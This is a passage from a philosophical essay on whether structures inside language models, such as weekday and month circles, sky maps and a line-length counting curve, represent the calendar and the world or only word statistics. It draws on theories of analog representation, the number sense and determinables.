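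This seems to favour the view that the circle represents the calendar rather than words about it. "Ski", "beach" and "December" have little in common except their relation to the time of year, and a structure that captures the common cause of many correlations might reasonably count as representing that cause. It would also be odd to say that the circle represents how months occur together when it remains after that information is deleted.

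However, the model need not represent the hidden variable, even though that variable helps explain the text. The algorithm finds the strongest patterns in a table, and would find the same ones if the numbers had arisen by accident. The variable is also not quite the same as the calendar. December is a summer month in Sydney, but "December" still appears with "ski" in English text, presumably because most of the writers live in the north. So *t* corresponds to the season that a passage is about. The deletion therefore does not rule out a subtler word-statistics reading, on which the circle mirrors how the names of months occur with the whole vocabulary.

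The evidence is weaker for the week. Karkada and colleagues ran the deletion experiment on months, and it is unclear how many words are as typical of Tuesdays as "ski" is of winter.

### Where text and calendar disagree

The two readings imply different errors, so the best evidence comes from cases where word use doesn't match the calendar. "May," for example, is also a verb, so its vector in a word embedding lies away from those of the other months. That position is an error if the circle represents the calendar, but correct if it represents word use.

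Under Shea's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence, the relations between word embeddings represent word statistics, if they represent anything. Training uses the dot products between vectors and measures success by how well they match the co-occurrence scores. Moving "May" onto the circle would improve the match with the calendar but worsen the match with the text.

Language models, unlike raw word counts, take account of context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the sentence "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the activation passed through the layers. The model's circle thus fits the calendar better than the counts would predict. The circle may still fit the statistics of "May" used as the name of a month, but anyone who says so is already sorting the word's uses by what they refer to, unless they can sort them by their typical contexts alone.

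Stars are a similar case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, asked large open models questions such as what lies close to a given object in the night sky. They could recover a map of the sky from the activations in most of the models, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees in the better ones. Storan and colleagues looked for the same map in word counts. They found no sign of it in their general Wikipedia sample, because the names mostly appear there in other senses. They found a rough version in four old guides to observing the stars, which contain less than a hundredth as much text. However, they had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts matched the sky, and about one of the 24 would pass their threshold by chance. They estimate that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a map as clear as the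 one in the largest model.

Word statistics can therefore account for the sky map, but only the statistics of texts written to describe where things are in the sky. This doesn't refute the word-statistics reading, but makes it less of a rival to the view that the map represents the sky, because we can pick out the relevant texts only by their relation to the sky.

### What training rewards

If content depends on what explains a system's success, we need to know what counts as success for a language model. Williams looks for the answer in training. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to how much probability the model gave the actual token. If people usually complete a sentence with a falsehood, the model does better by predicting the falsehood. Pre-training therefore stabilises a disposition to produce likely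 text.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training. Companies may ask the raters to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Raters can then reject an answer because it is false, so Williams argues that such a model acquires the additional task of answering truthfully.

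The imagined move of Poland's capital to Kraków separates describing the world from predicting text. A similar case for the week would be a law, passed after training and not yet widely known, that adds an eighth day after Sunday. A model that outputs Monday as the day after Sunday would be wrong about the new week but would still match what people write.

GPT-2 had only the first kind of training, so on this view its weekday circle can only get its content by helping to predict text. The circle could still represent the calendar, because, as Williams points out, a model might work out the facts as a step towards likely text. For instance, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes. But it might equally go straight from one word to another, so we can't tell from the task alone which structure the model uses.

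Feedback also rewards truth less directly than Williams's argument requires. Raters can reward only what seems true to them, and raters who had missed the news from Poland would mark "Kraków" as a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), who defend the view that language models represent the world in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, concede that the immediate pressure in training is towards plausible or pleasant text. Raters hardly ever make mistakes about the week, but this creates a different problem. The true answer and the approved answer are nearly always the same, so we can't tell from the history of rewards which of them mattered.

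### Can a model that only reads represent the world?

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone can never give a system access to meaning. In their thought experiment, which Williams retells, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut in connection with the word "coconut", so it seems unable to represent coconuts. Bender and Koller say a language model is in the same position.

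Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that a system's internal states can be about the world even if it has no senses or body. The states must carry information about things in the world, and a process of selection must have favoured them because they carry it. They restate the case in a later blog post with the same title, arguing that text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it, and that we ourselves know about quarks and ancient cities only through such indirect links. Further training on feedback for factual accuracy then supplies the selection, because states that help a model give true answers survive it. They accept that models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on human intermediaries.

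Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks this difference is decisive. Theories that base content on selection became credible through cases such as frogs, which go hungry if they snap at the wrong things. On this view, a language model merely borrows its raters' connection to the world. The objection seems too strong as it stands, since a pupil who learns the order of the months from a teacher's corrections can still think about months. But it is fair to ask what the pupil has, beyond correction, that the model lacks.

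More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may be enough in domains with strict rules. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the best-known example, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could predict the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the board positions encoded in such models also affect the models' output.

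The calendar is more like Othello than like coconuts, because strict rules determine which day follows which and almost everything people write is consistent with them. An octopus that had mastered the names of the seven days could say which day comes three days after Sunday, but it could not tell whether today is Sunday unless someone mentioned it. This suggests that a system may be able to represent the order of the week from text alone, while other people's use of the words links each position to actual days.

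The week is a convention, so how people use the names of its days is part of the facts about it. The gap between representing Monday and representing the role of the word "Monday" is therefore narrower than the same gap for coconuts. The gap is wider for months than for days of the week, because months track the seasons, which would occur even if nobody named them.

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* offers a third candidate. It treats a language model as something like a scientific model and argues that the model represents a class of "appropriate" texts, which its makers define through their choices of data and feedback. They remove duplicated paragraphs, texts with blacklisted words and texts that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. This claim is about the whole model, not about a circle inside it. The word-statistics reading still needs one correction,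 because the statistics that a model learns are not simply those of how people write.

### An experiment to separate the readings

Williams's test improves the match with the world and the match with text separately, so it works only where the two differ. They may differ for "Australia" and "Sydney", which people probably mention together more often than "Australia" and "Canberra".

For a calendar circle, researchers could compute how the month names would be arranged if only their use in text mattered. They would then move the model's month activations towards that arrangement and, separately, the same distance towards an evenly spaced calendar. Moving them towards a third, arbitrary arrangement would show how much harm comes from the disturbance alone. Success should be measured by true answers if the model has had feedback for truthfulness, and by the probability it gives to real text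 if it has only learned to predict text. If the circle stands for the calendar, the model should do better with the calendar arrangement than with the one based on text. That result would be most striking in a model trained only on prediction, because it would mean that the model uses the calendar even to predict text.

Later layers have adapted to the existing arrangement, so any change might make the model worse. To account for this, researchers could briefly retrain those layers with the circle held in each arrangement, and compare the best performance the model reaches with each one.

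Researchers could also alter the training text by adding thousands of sentences about a fictional "March and October Society" while leaving every statement about dates correct. If March's activation then moved towards October's, even in sentences about the month, the circle would reflect word use. If the model also began to confuse March with October in calendar questions, its calendar answers would depend on that structure. If the activation stayed in place, even though the new pattern was strong enough to shift a word embedding, that would support the view that the circle represents the calendar.

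Both experiments need a task in which the model uses the relations between points on the circle. Month addition is a poor choice for Llama, because Llama does the addition with its number circles. Predicting the weather or the harvest from the month would be a better first task, if researchers can first show that the model's predictions depend on how close the months are on the circle.

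## Analog representation of magnitude

A language model uses the relations between points on a curve to predict where a line of text will break. The curve encodes the number of characters in the line so far. An older theory describes how one quantity can stand for another. For example, the liquid in a thermometer rises as the temperature rises, which philosophers call analog representation.

### Magnitudes that rise and fall together

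A magnitude is a property that comes in greater and lesser amounts, such as length, weight or temperature. Maley, in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, builds on a 1971 account by David Lewis. Let *Q* be the magnitude represented and *P* the magnitude that represents it. The representation is analog, with resolution *r*, if it meets three conditions:

- The amount of *P* specifies the amount of *Q*.
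- *P* is a monotonic function of *Q*. As *Q* increases, *P* either never decreases or never increases.
- Any change in *P* reflects a change in *Q*, but *P* may stay the same when *Q* changes by no more than *r*.

A representation can be analog without being continuous. The second hand of a ticking watch has a resolution of one second because it stands still between ticks, but whenever it moves farther around the dial, more time has passed. On a digital display, "34" is a different pattern from "33" but not a greater one.

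Nelson Goodman's rival definition, from 1968, requires density, meaning that there is a third vehicle between any two vehicles and a third content between any two contents. This excludes the ticking watch. In *The Structure of Analog Representation* (2022), Lee, Myers and Rabin argue that the definition is both too strict and too lenient. A map that uses 100 shades of red for 100 population densities, with darker shades for denser populations, seems analog even though it has no shade between the 34th and the 35th. A map that pairs infinitely many shades with population densities at random meets Goodman's requirement but doesn't seem analog. It would also be useless, because someone who mistook one shade for a similar one could be wrong by hundreds of people per square kilometre.

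Lee and colleagues look instead at the rule that maps vehicles to contents. Suppose someone assigns temperatures to the heights of a thermometer's liquid one by one, at random, and by luck every height gets its usual temperature. The readings are all correct, but Lee and colleagues deny that this thermometer is analog, because its rule doesn't depend on which heights are greater. On their account, a system is analog to the extent that its rule maps relations among vehicles to relations among contents.

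They measure this extent in three ways. Mirroring is the largest share of the system that matches its contents perfectly. Suppose neighbouring points on a weekday ring are meant to stand for neighbouring days, but Monday and Tuesday have swapped places. We have to drop two days to restore a perfect match, so the ring scores 5/7. Purity falls when a system also relies on arbitrary labels. For example, a chart might use three sizes of letter to show the populations of ten cities, but identify each city by an arbitrary letter. Mass is the number of elements we can tell apart by their relations alone, which is seven for a weekday ring in the right order.

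Nobody states a rule for interpreting a trained network, as a thermometer's makers can for a thermometer, so the natural substitute is whatever later processing does with the vehicles. Suppose a network represents the days of the week in order around a ring, but answers calendar questions with seven detectors and a lookup table. It then resembles the lucky thermometer, because its rule ignores the order of its vehicles. On this reading, the account comes close to Shea's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence.

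Maley objects that Lee and colleagues base their account on isomorphism. The ticking watch is not isomorphic to time, because there are far more moments than positions of the hand. Lee and colleagues could reply that each position represents a whole second. But then a stopwatch that shows thousandths of a second would represent different things from the watch, even though it seems to represent the same thing more finely.

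### Are structural and analog representation one kind?

Maley (2026) argues that structural and analog representation are exactly the same type, and that a map is more complicated than a thermometer only because it has more dimensions. In a greyscale photograph, the grey level at each point varies with the brightness of the matching point in the scene, and the positions of the points match too. A thermometer's reading varies over time rather than space, but an array of thermometers read at one moment would make a heat map. Maley therefore sees no deep division between Facchin's structural maps and structural spaces.

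The thesis also separates two kinds of detector. A supermarket conveyor belt could use either kind to stop when a carton of milk reaches the end. One sensor measures the distance to the carton and switches the belt off when that distance falls below a certain value. The other switches the belt off when the carton interrupts a beam of light. Both sensors have two states, but we could give the distance sensor ten or a thousand, and it would track distance more finely. We couldn't refine the beam sensor this way, because the carton either interrupts the beam or doesn't. Maley concludes that only the distance sensor is a limiting case of structural representation, correcting Nirshberg and Shapiro's claim that all detectors are.

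Maley does not offer this as a theory of what makes something a representation. For example, a statue in an office probably warms and cools with the air, but it doesn't represent the air's temperature. Maley also agrees with Nirshberg and Shapiro that an order-preserving match does not determine what a state represents. The identity thesis therefore has the same problems of content as structural theories.

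### A ring has no overall more and less

Maley's definition requires that, of any two different amounts, one is greater. Positions in a cycle, such as the days of the week, do not meet this requirement. Lee and colleagues raise the same problem with hue. Red is neither more nor less than green in hue, yet a photograph that represents the hues of a scene by its own hues is surely analog.

Maley could partly answer this objection. A neuron in the visual cortex that prefers lines at a certain angle fires less as a line turns away from that angle in either direction. Maley counts this as analog, and the firing rate tracks closeness to the preferred angle, which comes in degrees. The Monday axis of the weekday ring is analog in the same sense, but it tracks closeness to Monday rather than the days themselves.

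A better reply is that the distances between points represent the intervals between days. On an evenly spaced ring of radius 1, the straight-line distance is 0.87 between days one step apart, 1.56 for two steps and 1.95 for three, so distance increases with the interval, as the definition requires. But the vehicle is then a pair of points, and the content is an interval. This reply saves the thesis only if the network responds to such distances, and there is little evidence that it does for the weekday ring.

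Neither reply covers the circles that small networks use for addition modulo 113. Those circles are among the clearest structural representations in any network, but they preserve addition rather than numerical order, so they don't represent one magnitude by another. Lee and colleagues' account includes them because it allows relations of any kind among any number of things. The identity thesis is therefore plausible on their broad definition of "analog" but too narrow on Maley's.

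### The number sense and Weber's law

People and many other animals can judge roughly how many things they see or hear without counting. Psychologists call this ability the number sense, or the approximate number system. Clarke and Beck review the evidence for it in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*. In one experiment, Xu and Spelke showed six-month-old infants pictures of eight dots until the infants lost interest. The infants then looked longer at pictures of 16 or four dots, but not 12. When the first pictures showed 16 dots, infants looked longer at 32 or eight, but not 24. The experimenters controlled for brightness, density and dot size.

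These judgments follow Weber's law, by which how easily two amounts can be told apart depends on their ratio. It is easier to tell 8 from 10 than 10 from 12, though both pairs differ by two, because the first ratio is larger (1.25 rather than 1.2). It is as easy to tell 10 from 5 as from 20, because both ratios are 2.

The Weber fraction is the relative difference that someone needs in order to tell two amounts apart reliably. With a fraction of 0.2, a person can distinguish 10 dots from 12 and 100 from 120, but will often fail with 100 and 110. The smallest noticeable difference, Δ*S*, grows in proportion to the amount *S*:

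Δ*S*/*S* = *k*, so here Δ*S* = 2 at *S* = 10, and Δ*S* = 20 at *S* = 100.

An analog representation on a logarithmic scale would behave like this, since ln 12 − ln 10 and ln 120 − ln 100 are both about 0.18. If the same amount of noise affects every point on the scale, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally hard to tell apart. Maley's definition allows a logarithmic scale, because a logarithm is monotonic, but its single resolution *r* must then apply to the scale, not to the number of dots. There is also no sharp threshold. Clarke and Beck point out that people might tell 999 from 1,000 slightly more often than chance given enough attempts.

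### What does the number sense represent?

Clarke and Beck think that the number sense represents numbers, including fractions such as 3.5 but not irrational numbers such as √2. The main objection is that numbers are precise and the number sense is not. The psychologist Rafael Núñez, for example, argues that a system that only tends to treat eight as different from seven does not represent eight, and he calls such abilities "quantical" rather than numerical.

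Clarke and Beck reply that weights, like numbers, are precise, yet we can represent someone's weight imprecisely, as about that of an American football linebacker. They distinguish what a mental state refers to from how the state presents it. For example, people can think about water without knowing its chemistry. This reply seems right, and it removes a reason to deny that the number sense represents number, but other contents might fit the number sense's imprecision equally well.

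Ancient Greek mathematicians had a theory of magnitudes that covered both whole numbers and continuous quantities such as lengths. The philosopher Tyler Burge proposes that the number sense represents these "pure magnitudes", without specifying whether they are discrete or continuous. Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021) defend this proposal as the more economical explanation.

Clarke and Beck's best evidence against less specific contents is that number depends on what one counts. A cupboard holds twice as many shoes as pairs of shoes, but the shoes weigh the same however one groups them. When experimenters joined dots with thin lines, people judged that there were fewer, and small breaks in the lines greatly reduced this effect. So the number sense responds to how a scene divides into objects. Weber's law alone is not enough to show that an animal represents number. Elephants' choices followed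 it when they picked the bucket with more sunflower seeds by smell, but they may simply have chosen the stronger odour.

*The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021) proposes instead that people perceive multitudes of objects, not numbers, which keeps the dependence on objects. *Sizes, ratios, approximations* (2021) accepts that the number sense represents positive whole numbers but argues that the evidence for fractions supports only ratios. Brown, in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, questions the assumption that a perceptual state must refer to something in our scientific picture of the world. Without that assumption, many contents besides number fit the evidence.

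Christopher Peacocke separates several things that "imprecise" can mean. *Magnitudes* treats magnitudes as real and irreducible, and distinguishes a type of magnitude, such as distance, from a specific one, such as the distance of one metre. *Distinguishing the specific from the recognitional and the canonical* (2021) applies a similar distinction to number. Someone who sees a flock can perceive it as having *that many* birds, which presents a specific number even if the person could not recognise the same number again or say which it was. Poor discrimination is therefore weak evidence that the content is vague or general.

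### Logarithmic spacing in language models

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) looked in language models for the logarithmic spacing of magnitudes behind Weber's law. Cacioli recorded activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and compared the distances between activations with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 with the plain differences. The logarithmic scale also fit better in Mistral-7B, and in both models it fit better for durations and physical distances too.

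The models' behaviour did not follow from this geometry. On questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, Llama had a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range, but Mistral did not produce one in that range. Both models performed at chance when they compared durations or distances. Cacioli also pushed activations along the direction that best predicted a number's logarithm. In early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, this affected the answers 4.1 times as much as pushing in random directions. In later layers, where the pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

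The later layers thus contain a magnitude that rises with the numbers, but there is little evidence that the models use it to compare numbers. A push along a straight line might miss some uses of a curve, so the result does not rule out those uses. Word statistics could also explain the spacing. Cacioli found that small numbers were much more common than large ones in 500,000 web documents, and a logarithmic scale spaces the common numbers farther apart.

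### How a language model keeps track of a line

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much better example of a model using such a representation. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose so that no line exceeded a fixed width, which they varied from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly. In one example with a limit of 50, the current line holds 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted.

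The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn how long each token is and add the lengths up. Several attention heads in the first layer do this together. Each makes a rough estimate of the total from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and adjusts it if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, and the sum of the outputs traces a curve. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

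According to Gurnee and colleagues, one reason this one-dimensional curve bends through about six dimensions is resolution. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line, the model would need very large activations for the high counts. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A winding curve keeps neighbouring counts apart while the activations stay similar in size.

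The bending also causes what the researchers call ringing. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their activations falls below zero, rises above it and falls again. The researchers found the same pattern in a simulation where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. Ringing may therefore be a general result of packing a long sequence into few dimensions.

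The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a second curve. Attention heads compare activations by dot product, so if counts and widths lay on straight lines, the score would be their product. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would score 2,250, while a count of 60 in a 100-character line would score 6,000, although the first line is much nearer its end.

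A simple circle avoids this problem. Put count *i* at angle α*i* and width *k* at angle α*k*, with α small enough that the range covers less than a full turn. If a head rotates the counts forward by αε before it takes the dot product, the score is

cos(α(*k* − *i* − ε)).

This score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. With ε = 5, a count of 45 in a 50-character line and a count of 95 in a 100-character line both get the top score.

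The model's "boundary heads" do something similar on the more complicated curves. Such a head raises the highest cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths from about 0.25 to almost 1, while a random head in the same layer produces almost no alignment. One boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. The sum of their outputs forms a third curve, which represents the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the network, this number and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

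### What the interventions showed

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace that contains the character count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the part of the activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a break. They could also control the prediction by changing the number of characters remaining.

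The researchers could also mislead the model by changing its input. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to computer code, where it can make sense to count from somewhere other than the last line break. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line distracted these heads and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs came mainly from code, and the disruption tended to be greater when the heads were more distracted.

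These results are good evidence that the model uses the curve, and the boundary heads show which relation it uses. Position along the curve increases with the count, so the curve is analog on Maley's definition. But the model compares counts by taking dot products, not by measuring distance along the curve, and ringing prevents the dot products from rising steadily as two counts get closer. The heads use a single transformation that matches each count, all along the curve, to a width a few characters larger. Lee and colleagues' account describes this better, because the relation that the rule preserves can be "larger by a fixed amount".

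### Count, length or distance to the break?

The first curve is unlikely to represent the distance to the line break, because the model computes that separately. After 42 characters, a 50-character line has 8 left and a 100-character line has 58. The count is the same in both, and the boundary heads must take it as an input to compute how many characters remain. The separation is imperfect, since a few dictionary entries for the count also respond to line width, but the mechanism makes sense only if the count and the remaining distance are distinct.

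It is harder to tell whether the model represents a count of characters or a length, because every character in fixed-width text takes up the same space, so the two are always proportional. The model adds up the lengths of tokens and never picks out single characters, but it could still represent a count. Clarke and Beck defend a similar claim about the number sense by comparing it to depth perception. The visual system works out depth from cues such as the difference between the two eyes' images, yet it represents depth and not just the cues. In the same way, a system could represent number even if it estimated number from other quantities.

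The imprecision of the representation also doesn't settle whether it is of a count or a length, since a rough version of either would look the same. Probes could recover the count only to within about five characters, and the dictionary entries cover wider ranges as the count grows, much as neurons tuned to larger numbers in monkeys' brains respond less precisely. Burge's pure magnitudes are another candidate, because the boundary heads would work equally well whether the quantity was discrete or continuous.

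Use does rule out many other contents. The state has to be in the same units as the line width and the length of the next word, or the comparisons would fail. Use also gives a reason to call the "@@" effect an error. On Shea's account, the count helps the model because it matches how much of the current line is full, and a stray "@@" in ordinary prose makes that match worse. Without such a reason, we could say that the state correctly represents the number of characters since the last line break or "@@", which is the disjunction problem again.

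In proportional type, a line's character count and its length can vary separately, because "W" takes up more space than "i". If a publisher breaks lines by their printed width, a model that gave more weight to wide letters would predict the breaks better. Researchers could train a model on such text and check whether its curve came to follow printed width. If it did, the curve in that model would represent length. For Claude 3.5 Haiku on fixed-width text, making the curve match count more closely would make it match length more closely to the same degree, so the way the model uses the curve doesn't determine which of the two it represents. This seems harmless, since no explanation of where the model breaks its lines depends on the answer.

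## Determinable content and the points between weekdays

Lines of text reach every character count from 1 to 150, so real inputs produce activations all along the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines. The points on the weekday ring come from only seven names, and most of any curve drawn through those points lies between them. Whether those stretches represent anything depends on what the ring as a whole represents. The old distinction in logic between determinables and determinates helps to describe what that could be.

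### Determinables and determinates

The logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in *Logic, Part I* (1921). A determinable is a general property, such as colour, and its determinates are specific ways of having it, such as red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* points out that the terms are relative, since red is a determinate of colour but a determinable for scarlet.

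Johnson thought that "Red is a colour" works differently from "Plato is a man", despite their similar form. Plato belongs with other men because they share the property of being human, but red, yellow and green share no further property that makes them colours. They belong together because of the special way in which they differ from one another. Red differs from blue in this way, but not from circular. A surface that is red all over can't also be blue. The differences also vary in size. Red differs more from yellow than from orange, so orange comes between them.

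Johnson added that such an order can be discrete or continuous. In a discrete order, each determinate has a next one. In a continuous order, there is always another determinate between any two. Either kind can be cyclic. Days of the week seem to be a discrete cyclic case, because Tuesday follows Monday with no day between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a geometrical version of this idea that the philosopher Eric Funkhouser proposed in 2006. Each way the determinates can vary is an axis of a "property space". For colour, the axes are hue, saturation and brightness. The whole space corresponds to the determinable, a single point to a fully specific determinate, and a region to a property of intermediate specificity, such as red. An axis can be discrete or continuous.

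Funkhouser's model suggests that a feature manifold represents a determinable and each point on it represents a determinate. The weekday ring would represent day of the week, and one of its points would represent Tuesday. A sentence about Tuesday produces only one point, so "the ring represents day of the week" must be shorthand. An activation that lies on the ring represents something as having some day of the week, and its position represents which day.

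This proposal would explain why the points are mutually exclusive, since an activation can be in only one place on the ring. The distances between points would also naturally represent how much the days differ.

"Determinate" in this sense means specific. In the other sense, content is determinate if there is a fact about which of several rival assignments is right. Content can be determinate in either sense without being determinate in the other. Tuesday's point may be fully specific about which day is involved, even if it is unsettled whether the point represents the day or the word. A state could also definitely represent that something happened on some day of the week without representing which day.

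Most philosophers assume that any coloured thing in the world has some particular colour, but representations need not be so specific. The encyclopedia mentions Evan Fales's example of an imagined speckled hen, which may have spots but no particular number of them. Similarly, a network that reads "She will call one day next week" might represent a day but no particular day.

### Reading the same vehicle more or less specifically

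In *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle*, Kulvicki (2014) argues that analog representations are useful because people can read them at many levels of specificity. If the mercury in a thermometer stands between the marks for 73 and 74, a careful reader can estimate the temperature to a fraction of a degree. Someone deciding whether to wear a jacket can see that the mercury is above 50. Each rough description of the height corresponds to a rough description of the temperature. According to Kulvicki, the thermometer represents all of these contents, from the most specific to the least.

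The phrase "the freezing point of water" also picks out an exact temperature, which is below 40 °F. But no rough description of the phrase's letters corresponds to "below 40 °F", so the phrase doesn't represent the temperature in that less specific way. A thermometer that matched heights to temperatures at random would have the same limitation, because a small range of heights would cover unrelated temperatures.

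On this view, a representation can be analog without being continuous. Kulvicki counts a thermometer that rises in one-degree steps as analog because it still allows many rough readings, but excludes one with just two heights, for freezing and not freezing, because it allows almost none. The boundary is vague and depends on what users need.

The weekday ring could support readings of this kind. On an evenly spaced ring, only Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday have projections above 0.5 on the Tuesday axis, so a later layer that responded to any projection above 0.5 would be reading "early in the week". This makes the disjunctive labels for single directions more plausible, since "Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday" is a less specific value of the same determinable.

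The order of the points affects which rough readings are available. There are 127 ways to choose one or more days from seven. In the plane of an evenly spaced ring, a threshold on one direction can pick out 43 of them, namely every run of one to six consecutive days and the whole week. An alphabetical ring would also allow 43 groups, but "early in the week" (Monday to Wednesday) would not be among them, because Friday would lie between Wednesday and Monday. This limit applies only to processing that reads the plane of the ring. The full activations have enough other dimensions for a later layer to pick out any group of days.

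On Kulvicki's account, a ring of just seven values could therefore have content at several levels of specificity, provided that something in the network reads the ring at the coarser levels. The account doesn't give content to the points between weekdays, since "early in the week" covers three days without requiring a point between any two of them.

### What could lie between Monday and Tuesday?

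If the whole curve has content, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something. It might represent a time, if the determinable is time in the week, which is continuous, instead of day of the week. Tuesday would then be a 24-hour region of the property space, and each hour would take up about 2.1 degrees of an evenly spaced circle. If Tuesday's average activation stood for noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees away.

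Another candidate is a divided expectation, such as an even chance that the train leaves on Monday or on Tuesday. The point might also represent nothing. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Ingvar Johansson's view that any two determinates of one determinable can be continuously connected. On that view, day of the week is a determinable only if the days can be continuously connected. This seems too strict, since Johnson's own examples include whole numbers, and nothing continuously connects a collection of seven things to one of eight.

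The point halfway between two weekdays could have content even if no sentence produces it. A thermometer's column may never have stood at exactly 73.51 degrees, but that height still has a meaning because the same rule covers every height. We therefore need to know whether any input puts an activation between two days and whether later layers treat such an activation as intermediate.

### The evidence for a continuous ring

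Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon. To see whether other phrases would fall between the corners, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where activations for the plain weekday names varied most. The "very early" version of each day was shifted towards the day before, and the "very late" version towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time. The plots don't show whether the model uses these shifts.

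Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations with its answers to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They treated each answer as a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two lists *p* and *q* as

*d*(*p*, *q*) = (1/√2) ‖√*p* − √*q*‖,

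which is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no possible answers in common. By this measure the answers form a ring of their own, and distances along it have the correlation of 0.99 with distances along the ring of activations at layer 28. For straight lines between activations the figure was 0.89.

They then steered the model by moving its activation from one day's average to another's in 50 small steps. Steps along the curve moved the model's answers through the days in order, but steps along a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. They also chose a smooth sequence of answers and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the curve better than a straight line did (*R*² of 0.77 against 0.42).

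This is good evidence that the arrangement of the days at layer 28 affects the answers, but much weaker evidence about the gaps between them. The correlation of 0.99 compares pairs of days, so it involves only the seven averages. Steering does pass through the gaps, but halfway from Monday to Tuesday the model divides its probability between the two names rather than naming a time between them.

In the same study, steering was just as orderly for letters of the alphabet, although nothing comes between M and N. It was also orderly when the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and the model learned the arrangement from a random walk. Steering can therefore be smooth even where there are no intermediate values to represent.

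### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues responded to both studies in October 2026. They fitted the same kind of closed curve through the seven weekday averages but intervened much earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, they changed the weekday name's activation at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence in layer 28.

Gupta and colleagues' main prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Weekday names receive only about 2% of the next-token probability after these prompts, compared with about 74% after the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Gupta and colleagues worried that a prompt whose answer must be one of seven words might make any representation look discrete.

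Moving the activation around the ring at a constant speed changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Steering at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly. The prompts can't explain this difference, because on the questions from the earlier study the response was still step-like at layer 2 and smooth near the end of the network. The contrast between the days and the gaps also grew from layer to layer. A smooth response to late steering may therefore show only that late activations translate almost directly into probabilities, with few layers left to sharpen the difference between one day and the next.

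Gupta and colleagues also measured overall sensitivity at individual points, using the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is a table of how much each component of the later activation changes when each component of the earlier one changes slightly, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm was low in seven regions on and around the ring, each centred on a day and extending inwards and outwards like a spoke.

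The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Overall (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

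The pattern is strong for movement along the ring in two of the models and weak in other directions. In GPT-2 XL, it is nearly absent except along the ring.

Low sensitivity is relevant because earlier studies found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. If the ring were one continuous variable, we would expect equal movements to have roughly the same effect anywhere on it. The fly's head-direction ring behaves this way in the standard model, where a bump pushed to a new position can stay there. In Llama, a small push along the ring away from Monday has much less effect than the same push in the gap. Points near Monday therefore all seem to have the same content, namely Monday.

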